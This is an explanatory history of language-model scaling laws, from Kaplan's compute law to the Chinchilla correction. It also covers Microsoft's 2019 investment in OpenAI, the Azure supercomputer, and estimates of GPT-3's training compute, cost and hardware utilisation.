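The compute law applies when the developer picks the best model size for each budget and uses small batches. It held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, from tiny networks to models the size of GPT-2. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

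A model's shape affected its loss much less than its size did. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 narrower layers. Under the first law, removing a third of a model's parameters would also raise its loss by 3%. A developer could therefore choose a shape that suited the hardware, as Google had done with the very wide T5-11B, with only a modest increase in loss.

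The laws depended somewhat on the network's design. LSTMs, an older type of network, predicted the first words of a passage as well as transformers did but were worse at later ones. The choice of text mattered less. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on WebText2 but fell with model size at almost the same rate.

### Why the formulas favoured larger models

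Training compute is proportional to parameters × batch size × steps, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer steps. To find the best compromise, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S steps:

loss = (6.5e13 ÷ N)^0.077 + (2,100 ÷ S)^0.76

The first term is the loss that remains however long the model trains. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. Training for ten times as many steps shrinks the second term by 83%, while using ten times as many parameters shrinks the first by only 16%. Longer training therefore soon removes most of the second term, and after that only a larger model reduces the loss much further. For any compute budget, the best point to stop training is when the second term is about a tenth of the first.

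The rule for spending follows from that fixed ratio:

1. Both terms must shrink by the same factor as the loss. Dividing the loss by f takes f^(1/0.077), or f^13.0, times as many parameters and f^(1/0.76), or f^1.3, times as many steps.
2. The critical batch size grows by f^4.8.
3. Compute grows by the product of all three, f^19.1.
4. Parameters therefore grow as compute^(13.0/19.1), or compute^0.68.

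Kaplan and colleagues give an exponent of 0.71 for this calculation, apparently because they rounded differently. When they looked directly at which model size worked best for each compute budget, they got 0.73, the figure people usually quote. The number of tokens used in training grows as compute^0.27.

| | Exponent | 10× compute | 165× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.73 | 5.4× | 42× |
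| Tokens read | 0.27 | 1.9× | 4.0× |
| Batch size | 0.24 | 1.7× | 3.4× |
| Steps | 0.03 | 1.07× | 1.2× |
| Loss | −0.050 | 11% lower | 22.5% lower |

A 22.5% fall in loss, for example from 2.5 to 1.94, would lower perplexity from 12 to 7. The number of training steps hardly changes, so nearly all of the extra compute can go into larger models and larger batches, and more chips can share that work. If the chips could split the larger model efficiently, training would not have to take much longer. Kaplan and colleagues therefore called for more research on model parallelism, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

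"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended stopping training much earlier than was typical. Developers usually trained until the loss was within about 2% of the value it would converge to. By the paper's formulas, a model 2.7 times as large could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if training stopped when the loss was 10% above the larger model's own converged value.

GPT-3 did not follow the rule exactly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts it into FLOP:

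best number of parameters ≈ 3.6e-6 × compute^0.73

This gives 12 billion parameters for GPT-2's compute, eight times as many as GPT-2 had. It gives about 510 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, trained on only 100 billion tokens. Allowing for the compute lost by training at the critical batch size would lower the GPT-3 parameter estimate to about 310 billion. GPT-3 was smaller than either estimate and was trained on more text. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware constraints often led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was ideal.

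The scaling laws still influenced GPT-3. Kaplan and his nine co-authors all worked on it, and Brown and colleagues cited the smooth fall in loss with scale as a reason to expect a much larger model to be better at learning tasks from a few examples.

### Doubts at the time

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained their power laws, so they could not say when the laws would stop working. They knew the laws had to fail eventually, because under a power law the loss would approach zero, but no one can predict every word of a text, so the lowest possible loss is above zero.

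Kaplan and colleagues' formulas also contradicted each other at large scale. The compute law predicts that loss falls as compute^−0.05. But efficient training adds data so slowly that, under the data law, loss can fall only as about compute^−0.03. At some point, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They put that point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (8.6e23 FLOP), a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though each could be off by a factor of ten. They speculated that a transformer might by then have learned everything it reliably could from text.

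"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the point where its laws would contradict each other as many orders of magnitude away. The estimated point was at about 700 times the compute of the paper's largest run, which is less than three orders of magnitude, and four months later GPT-3 used more than a third of the compute needed to reach it. Because the estimate was uncertain, GPT-3 might already have passed the point, so its loss tested whether the laws still held.

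The laws also predicted only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss made models better at useful tasks. They thought a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model could do, which would make a new model's abilities hard to predict even if its loss was predictable.

Other researchers doubted that the gains were worth the cost. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk and colleagues (2020) argued that models could not fully learn language from text alone and also needed perception, action and contact with people. As evidence of diminishing returns, they noted that Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM but scored only about 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA. They concluded that further tenfold increases in hardware and data were not the way to make progress.

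Brown and colleagues replied in the GPT-3 paper that this path still looked promising, because GPT-3 had scored 76% on LAMBADA, 8 points above the previous record. That is about 2.4 points for each doubling in size from Turing-NLG, so larger models were still improving. But both sides could accept the scaling laws, which predict a small gain from each doubling. Under the compute law, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The two sides disagreed about whether small, reliable gains would add up to something valuable, and a LAMBADA score could not show whether a model also needs experience of the world.

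### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers should increase parameters and training text about equally. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, where D is the number of tokens read:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The exponents for parameters and training tokens are similar, so neither can efficiently make up for a shortage of the other. Both should grow roughly as the square root of compute, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was clearly better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

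At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. With GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP, that gives 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The losses below come from the Hoffmann formula and cannot be compared with those of Kaplan and colleagues, who used different text.

| Way to spend 3.14e23 FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
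|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 510 billion | 100 billion | 0.2 | 2.07 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.00 |
| Hoffmann rule | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | 1.96 |

GPT-3's size was about midway between the two recommendations, differing from each by a factor of about three. The small differences in loss between these models correspond to large differences in compute. By this formula, a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3 with 40% of the compute. Following the Kaplan rule exactly would have been much less efficient, since an efficient run could have matched the resulting model with 10% of the compute. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 refit of the formula, these shares are about 60% and 20%.

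The correction changed how developers should allocate compute, but both sets of laws predicted that more compute would help. The correction also means that a run with GPT-3's training compute did not strictly require such a large model. A 51-billion-parameter model needs about 820 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits on 26 V100s instead of the 88 needed for GPT-3. OpenAI could have split the smaller model more easily, but would have needed over three times as much text to use the same compute.

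### Why the two studies disagreed

Much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Their vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so a model that represents each token with 128 numbers has 6.4 million embedding parameters. Their 2-layer model of that width had only 0.4 million other parameters, so they counted it as 17 times smaller than it was. For a model the size of GPT-2, embeddings add only about 5%. Among small models, the count therefore rose much faster than the true size, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with the compute budget than it did.

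Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested whether this could explain the gap. They assumed the Hoffmann formula was correct and used it to simulate training 20 models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues had studied. When they left out the embeddings and fitted a power law to the results, the exponent was close to 0.73. The same formula could therefore produce either group's exponent, depending on whether researchers counted embeddings and which model sizes they tested.

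Porian and colleagues trained models in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found three causes of the discrepancy. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models. They also hadn't tuned the training settings separately for each model size, and had used too long a warm-up, the initial period when the training program gradually increases the size of its adjustments to the model.

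The warm-up lasted 3,000 batches, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By the Hoffmann rule, a model with 20 million parameters should be trained on only 400 million tokens, so its training should have ended before the warm-up did. The long warm-up made short runs look worse than they were. On small budgets, it favoured models that were too small and trained for too long, which made the best model size seem to rise more steeply with budget than it did. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a related problem late in training, when the adjustments to the model gradually get smaller, but Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference.

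The two explanations overlap, because the embeddings and the last layer both grow with the vocabulary. Pearce and Song's simulation shows that counting alone could have produced most of the gap. But it assumed that every model had trained well, so it cannot rule out problems with warm-up or tuning as the actual cause.

### Re-analyses since 2025

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the parameter counts Hoffmann and colleagues reported did not always match the dimensions of their models, but recalculating the counts in two other ways still gave a best ratio of about 20.

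Two 2026 papers compared the formulas. One of them, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, fitted the formulas to runs that all had the same number of tokens per parameter, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. The Hoffmann formula explained 78% of the variation on average, and a formula from Kaplan and colleagues that combines parameters and data explained 50%. Part of that difference arose because the fitting program sometimes failed to move some constants from their starting values.

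*Skaling* (2026) suggests that Kaplan and colleagues were right to use a combined formula in which the benefit of more parameters depends on the amount of data, and vice versa. The Hoffmann formula instead adds the two effects independently. *Skaling* keeps the interaction but uses separate exponents for parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. On one large collection of training runs, this reduced prediction error relative to the Hoffmann formula by about two-thirds for larger models and about half for runs with more data. For the most distant predictions, the improvement was only about 6%.

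Many developers now deliberately use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Both rules minimise only the compute used in training. A small model trained for longer than they recommend takes more compute to train than an equally capable larger one, but less to run.

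## July 2019 to May 2020: who paid, and for what hardware

OpenAI began raising money for larger models ten months before it published its scaling laws. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Nellis (2019), in *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI*, found in US tax filings that OpenAI had spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in the 2017 tax year, about a quarter of its expenses. Some estimates put the cost of GPT-3's final training run alone above $7.9 million.

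### From nonprofit to capped profit

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which employed most of its staff and answered to the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) said it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

Unlike a nonprofit, the new company could offer investors a share of its profits, up to a limit. First-round investors would get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation that has conventional shares.

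In October 2019, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the organization would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019). By then, Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

### Microsoft's billion

On 22 July 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint press release that they would build new supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service (Microsoft, 2019). OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become its preferred partner for commercialising new technology. OpenAI (2019) said separately that Microsoft would also be its exclusive cloud provider, and that it needed the capital because developing more and more powerful systems took a lot of computing power. It planned to license some of its technology to pay for this. Selling a product was the obvious way to raise the money, but OpenAI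 thought that would mean changing its focus.

Accounts differ on how much of the $1 billion was cash. Both companies declined to tell Nellis whether Microsoft would pay in cash or Azure credits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, called it a cash investment, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, also described it as cash, much of which OpenAI would pay back to Microsoft for computing. In *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*, a New York Times report also carried by The Irish Times, Altman said most of the money would go on computing power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in the same report that Microsoft would not necessarily invest it all at once, and the payments could stretch over a decade or more.

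Two people familiar with a later deal told Fortune (2023) that much of the value of Microsoft's previous investment had also come as Azure computing. They may have meant Microsoft's second deal, an unannounced one for up to $2 billion in March 2021, rather than its first. Whether OpenAI received credits or received cash and spent it on Azure, it ended up with computing for GPT-3, and most of the money stayed with Microsoft.

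Court records from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the technology news site GeekWire went through in 2026, show how the deal came about. In 2016, Amazon was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million, and Altman then negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, spread over three years. In 2017, OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs to train its Dota 2 program. Microsoft worked out the cost and refused, so OpenAI went to Google instead.

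By June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had looked into Google's lead in training models and "got very, very worried". He and Nadella had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Bill Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

Microsoft got a commercial licence, exclusive cloud rights and an option to invest a second billion for its $1 billion investment. It also supplied 85% of the capital from OpenAI LP's limited partners, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions. Brockman had described Microsoft's stake to Fortune (2019) as "significant but not majority". That description and the 85% figure can both be true, since a share of the limited partners' capital is not the same as a share of the company. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded,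 Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment.

### The Azure supercomputer

In May 2020, at its Build conference, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had developed for OpenAI. Microsoft described it as a single system with 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server. It also said the machine would rank in the top five of the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

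Microsoft gave no speed to support its claim of a top-five place. According to AIwire (2020), such a place would have required more than 23.5 petaflop/s on Linpack, the test behind the list, which uses 64-bit numbers. The reference page *Microsoft supercomputers* marks the fifth place as unconfirmed, but it also cites a later Microsoft timeline that identifies the GPUs as V100s. The claim is plausible for that hardware. A V100 has a 64-bit peak of about 7.8 trillion FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them have a combined peak of 78 petaflop/s and would have needed only 30% of it to reach the top five. The ranking means little for AI training, which can use 16-bit numbers. At that precision the same GPUs peak at 1.25e18 FLOP/s, about ten times as much as one of Google's TPU v3 pods.

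Each server's network connection works out to 50 GB per second. If a server held eight GPUs, a common design, each GPU's share was about 6 GB per second. That was no more than each GPU had in Nvidia's Megatron-LM cluster, so splitting a single layer across servers would still have been slow.

The machine's 285,000 CPU cores are unusually many for training language models. At eight GPUs per server, its 10,000 GPUs would fill 1,250 servers, which could not have held 228 CPU cores each, so most of the cores were probably in separate servers. Programs that learn from simulated games, like OpenAI's Dota 2 player, need many CPUs to run the games, so OpenAI probably wanted the machine for such programs as well as for language models.

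The GPT-3 paper mentions only V100s in part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft and does not name the cluster, so it is an inference that GPT-3 was trained on this machine. The owner, the type of GPU and the date all fit. But "part of" a cluster suggests that training used fewer than 10,000 GPUs, and the 10,000 in Epoch AI's table may be the size of the whole machine that Microsoft announced. The cost estimates do not depend on the number of GPUs, because 5,000 GPUs for a month cost about as much as 10,000 for two weeks.

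### What GPT-3's final run cost

OpenAI did not publish what it paid, so every estimate is the estimated number of GPU-hours for the run multiplied by a price per hour. At peak speed, a single V100 would need about 700,000 hours for GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, roughly the published value for GPT-3, it would need 2.8 million hours. The table below assumes $3 per hour for renting a V100 on demand, which was about the list price at the time. A one-year commitment reduces the price by 37%, as on Google Cloud, and the last row uses a rough rule that owning the hardware saves 70%.

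| Price per GPU-hour | 20% utilisation | 25% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (on demand) | $10.5 million | $8.4 million | $4.2 million |
| $1.89 (one-year commitment) | $6.6 million | $5.3 million | $2.6 million |
| $0.90 (owned) | $3.1 million | $2.5 million | $1.3 million |

The most expensive case costs eight times as much as the cheapest, for exactly the same training compute.

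Published estimates vary about as much. In 2020, Lambda, which rents out GPUs, published a widely repeated estimate of $4.6 million. Using V100s that sustain 28 trillion FLOP/s (22% of their peak) at $1.50 an hour each would cost almost exactly that much, so the estimate combines realistic utilisation with a low price. In 2021, alexlyzhov gave a range of $5 million to $12 million without a source. A 2022 estimate put OpenAI's actual cost at $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. At 25% utilisation, $12 million would mean paying $4.30 an hour per GPU, well above the list price. That looks high for a customer whose largest investor owned the machine, though the interval also includes much lower costs.

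Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, an Epoch AI study, estimated costs in two ways. One used rental prices. The other treated hardware as something that loses value while it trains a model, and for GPT-3 the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018. Its share of the server raises this by 69%, and the network between servers adds another 23%, for a total of about $24,000.
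2. Newer GPUs do more for the same money, so the study assumes that older ones lose 28% of their value each year. By early 2020, the $24,000 would have shrunk to about $14,000.
3. At that point each GPU was losing about 50 cents of value an hour.
4. Over 2.8 million GPU-hours, the loss comes to about $1.4 million. Electricity adds roughly a tenth.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-3's whole development cost $4 million. They assume that development took 2.2 times as much compute as the final run, which implies about $1.8 million for the run alone. Across the models they studied, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. They expect the method based on the hardware's lost value to be accurate only to within a factor of three or four for a single model trained on GPUs.

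OPT-175B, the copy of GPT-3 that Meta released in 2022, provides a test of both methods. Its training log records a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the other gave $700,000. If the second method is too low by the same proportion for GPT-3, that run cost about $5 million instead of $1.8 million. One comparison is weak evidence for such a large correction, and the $2,500 figure was approximate.

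Lost value measures the cost to Microsoft, which owned the machine, while a rental price measures the cost to a customer. GPT-3's final run probably used up about $2 million of the hardware's value, and would have cost an ordinary customer between $4 million and $10 million. The price Microsoft charged OpenAI is not public.

OPT-175B is the same size as GPT-3, but the 2022 estimate for its final training run is $1.7 million (90% interval $1.5 million to $2.3 million), a seventh of the estimate for GPT-3. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which has 2.5 times the V100's peak speed. It also used Megatron-LM software, which by 2021 could reach 52% of peak, about twice GPT-3's utilisation. Together, the faster chip and higher utilisation would explain a fivefold fall in cost, and the rest of the fall is well within the uncertainty about prices.

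### The rest of the budget

OpenAI also had to pay for experiments, failed runs, tests and smaller models. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 4.5e22 FLOP, or 14% as much as the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate the whole project took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. About 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an open model of similar size, went into smaller models.

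The 2022 estimates were much higher for GPT-3, at $49 million for all the compute in the project (90% interval $15 million to $130 million). The estimate for OPT-175B was $6 million. Both were based on the assumption that a project costs three times as much as its final run. That would put GPT-3 at only $36 million, so the $49 million may be an average of simulated budgets, raised by a few very large ones.

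The $49 million is about twelve times the $4 million from Cottier and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from the price of a GPU-hour, since the two estimates for the final run differ by a factor of nearly seven. The allowance for experiments and failed runs accounts for another factor of about two.

Neither figure includes salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay and shares for researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of the cost of developing the four models they examined. Including staff, GPT-3 would have cost perhaps $6 million to $9 million by their accounting.

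Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at whole companies instead of single projects. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of models it released. Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%), which had disclosed their spending before going public in January 2026. MiniMax's share would be closer to 12% without its video models, whose training costs are very uncertain.

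These percentages do not apply to GPT-3. They cover all of a company's research at the time, including work for later models, so dividing $12 million by 9.6% would give GPT-3 a budget of $125 million, which is almost certainly too high. They also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

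### What the money bought

Google made its own chips, so it needed no investor. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v3 cost Google about $5,000, a compromise between the roughly $2,600 needed to manufacture one and the $10,700 that a comparable GPU would have sold for. By their method, training Meena for 30 days on a full pod used up about $180,000 of hardware. An outside customer would have paid $1.5 million at Google's list price of $2 per chip-hour. If Google could have rented those chips to someone else, its true cost was between those two totals.

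Google could also have afforded GPT-3. At the speed it measured for Meena, GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP would have taken one pod 12 weeks, or four pods three weeks, and used up about $500,000 of hardware. Google did not train such a model in 2020. Microsoft also had plenty of GPUs, and its researchers trained Turing-NLG on 256 of them. To train a model like GPT-3, a company needed the hardware and also had to believe that the result would justify tying up so much of it.

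OpenAI believed this but did not own the hardware to act on it. The main obstacle was getting thousands of GPUs in one place, on one fast network, for one customer, rather than the cost of the final run. Microsoft had donated $50 million of computing from 2016, several times most estimates of that cost, but the donation was spread over three years and did not oblige Microsoft to provide such a cluster. At 2018 prices, 10,000 V100s with their servers and network would have cost about $240 million, more than a hundred times the hardware value that GPT-3's final run used up. In 2017, Microsoft had refused to provide hardware on that scale at a loss. The 2019 agreement gave it a reason to build the machine, because OpenAI would spend most of the $1 billion on computing that it had to buy from Microsoft.

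## May 2020: GPT-3

The paper introducing GPT-3 came out on 28 May 2020, the same month that Microsoft announced its supercomputer for OpenAI. It describes eight models, the largest of which is GPT-3. All eight have the same design and were trained on the same text, so comparing them shows the effect of extra compute more clearly than comparing models from different companies.

### Eight sizes of one model

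OpenAI kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged for GPT-3. The main difference is that alternate layers limit each token's attention to nearby earlier tokens, which saves some arithmetic. Brown and colleagues trained every size of the model on 300 billion tokens. The compute totals below are from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Parameters | Layers | Width (numbers per token) | Batch (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
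|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 2.25e20 |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 6.41e20 |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 1.37e21 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 2.38e21 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 4.77e21 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 1.20e22 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 2.31e22 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 3.14e23 |

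The parameter count follows from the number of layers and the width. A layer of width d has about 12d² parameters: 4d² in the four matrices used for attention, and 8d² in the two feed-forward matrices, which expand each token's list to 4d numbers and shrink it again. For GPT-3:

96 layers × 12 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion

The embeddings add another 0.6 billion. With the total of about 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the counting rule gives 3.14e23 FLOP.

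GPT-3 has twice as many layers as GPT-2, and each is nearly eight times as wide. Most of the growth in parameters came from width, because the parameter count grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the number of layers.

Each model in the table took 1.7 to 2.9 times as much compute as the one before it, except the last, which took 13.6 times as much. OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so if GPT-3 can do something that the 13-billion-parameter model can't, the paper doesn't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually.

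### The training text

Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI downloaded 45 TB of compressed text covering 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 GB of it, choosing documents that resembled high-quality reference collections and removing near-duplicates. It then added four smaller collections that it considered better.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Share of training | Times read |
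|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

OpenAI oversampled the better sources. Wikipedia makes up less than 1% of the available tokens but 3% of those used in training. The model trained on it more than three times, while more than half of the Common Crawl text went unused. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting in exchange for better text. Their figures for WebText2 are slightly inconsistent, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be 3.5 passes through it, not the reported 2.9.

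GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. About 240 billion of them were new text rather than repeats, assuming no document came up twice in an incomplete pass through a dataset. GPT-2's dataset had only about 10 billion tokens, and by Epoch AI's compute estimate, training went through them about 20 times.

### Batches and the division of the model

OpenAI measured the gradient noise scale during training and used it to choose the batch size. For the largest model, this was 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's earlier formula gives a critical batch size of about 2.5 million tokens at a loss of 2.5 and 7 million at a loss of 2, so 3.2 million was a reasonable compromise between saving time and saving compute. Training on 300 billion tokens therefore took about 94,000 batches, compared with 600,000 for the smallest model.

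Each batch had 1,560 passages, so data parallelism alone could not have kept 10,000 GPUs busy, even if each GPU could have held the whole model. OpenAI combined tensor parallelism, which Nvidia had used for Megatron-LM, with pipeline parallelism. Brown and colleagues say they divided the model to minimise the data passing between servers, and chose the exact shape of each model partly to give the GPUs equal amounts of work. They do not say how many GPUs shared each copy of the model.

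Running the finished model also takes several GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 occupies 350 GB, which requires eleven V100s with 32 GB each. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024) notes that OpenAI had to split the model to run it as well as to train it.

### Checking the total against the hardware

The standard hardware figures for GPT-3 are 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s each. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* calculated the number of days from OpenAI's published total of 3.14e23 FLOP, so multiplying the figures together gives the same total but doesn't independently confirm it.

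| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 3.14e23 FLOP, V100s, part of a Microsoft cluster | OpenAI's paper |
| 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per GPU | OpenAI, in a private message to Patterson and colleagues |
| 10,000 GPUs | An Nvidia announcement, as Patterson and colleagues read it |
| 14.8 days | Calculated from the other three |

Patterson and colleagues say they needed a GPU count to fill in their table. They were estimating energy use, and two weeks on 10,000 GPUs gives the same estimate as 20 weeks on 1,000. Epoch AI also lists 10,000, but no model in its ranking by chip count matches that until GPT-4 in 2023. PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with eight times GPT-3's training compute, used 6,144. This adds to the suspicion that 10,000 was the size of Microsoft's whole machine and that GPT-3 used fewer GPUs for longer.

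The total GPU time is the more reliable figure. At 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, 3.14e23 FLOP takes 148,000 GPU-days. In July 2020, *Carbontracker* arrived at only 28,000 GPU-days, or 310 GPUs for 90 days, because it assumed that V100s would run at their full peak speed. It estimated the electricity use at about 190 MWh. Patterson and colleagues, using the power draw that OpenAI had measured, put it at 1,287 MWh, nearly seven times as much.

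The V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, so a speed of 24.6 trillion is 19.7% utilisation. At that utilisation the run took about 3.5 million GPU-hours, so the cost estimates that assume 20% are more accurate than the lower ones that assume 25%.

Google's PaLM paper is usually cited for a slightly higher utilisation, 21.3%. Part of the difference is in what it counts. According to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), the PaLM method counts this many operations for each token:

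6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads, Q the size of each head and T the length of the passage. The second term counts the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which the usual counting rule leaves out. For GPT-3, this term adds 2.8% and raises the utilisation to 20.2%. The remaining percentage point is unexplained but too small to affect any conclusion about the run.

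A larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figure of 24.6 trillion FLOP/s includes the work of recomputing activations to save memory. If it does, a quarter of the arithmetic was repeated, the useful speed was 18.5 trillion FLOP/s (about 15% utilisation), and the run took 197,000 GPU-days.

### Where the growth came from

Nearly all the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from the increase in model size. GPT-3 has about 113 times as many parameters (117 with both numbers rounded). Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-2 implies that it was trained on about 205 billion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.5 times as many. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 165-fold increase in compute.

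GPT-2's token count is the weak part of this comparison because OpenAI never published it. If GPT-2's chips ran at 30–50% of peak instead of the 20% implied by Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-2 was trained on between 310 billion and 520 billion tokens, more than GPT-3. The increase in model size would then more than account for the growth in compute.

The growth came from using more chips and training for longer. GPT-2 reportedly trained on 128 TPU v3 chips for a week, or about 900 chip-days, and GPT-3 used 165 times as many chip-days. If GPT-3 used 10,000 GPUs, it trained on 78 times as many chips as GPT-2 for about twice as long. The two kinds of chip had almost the same peak speed.

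Megatron-LM makes a better comparison because Nvidia trained it on V100s too. Shoeybi and colleagues report that 512 GPUs needed 2.10 days for 68,507 batches of the 8.3-billion-parameter model, so all 300,000 batches would have taken 9.2 days, or 4,700 GPU-days. GPT-3 took 31 times as many. How much faster each GPU ran depends on which of three estimates one accepts for Megatron-LM's compute:

| Megatron-LM's compute (FLOP) | Its speed per GPU (FLOP/s) | Growth to GPT-3 | From more GPUs | From longer training | From speed per GPU |
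|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8e21 (counting rule) | 1.92e13 | 40× | 19.5× | 1.6× | 1.28× |
| 9.1e21 (Epoch AI) | 2.24e13 | 35× | 19.5× | 1.6× | 1.10× |
| 1.2e22 (Nvidia's reported speed) | 2.95e13 | 26× | 19.5× | 1.6× | 0.83× |

If OpenAI's speed covers only useful arithmetic, the first row is the fairest comparison because it measures both models the same way. In that row, OpenAI's GPUs were somewhat faster than Nvidia's, despite training a model 21 times the size. They were slower only in the last row, which probably compares a speed that includes recomputation with one that does not. If both speeds include recomputation, each of OpenAI's GPUs did about 4% less useful work per second than each of Nvidia's.

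It is also uncertain how much of the growth came from using more GPUs and how much from training for longer. If GPT-3 was trained on 5,000 GPUs, it used about 10 times as many as Megatron-LM, for 3.2 times as long. But in all the estimates, most of the growth came from more total GPU time, and little or none from higher throughput per GPU.

Better chips therefore contributed nothing to the growth between these two models and almost nothing to the growth since GPT-2. OpenAI's V100s were even slower in practice than the TPUs that Google had used for Meena a few months earlier. Each TPU sustained 42.3 trillion FLOP/s and drew less power than a V100. GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much compute as Meena but 5.5 times as much electricity.

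Better chips mattered before 2019. The V100's predecessor, the P100, ran at only 6.7 trillion FLOP/s when Patterson and colleagues measured it on a small translation model. At that speed, training GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs would have taken 54 days instead of 15. The V100 made a run of this size much more practical, but it had been on sale since 2017, so it doesn't explain why the run happened in 2020 and not earlier.

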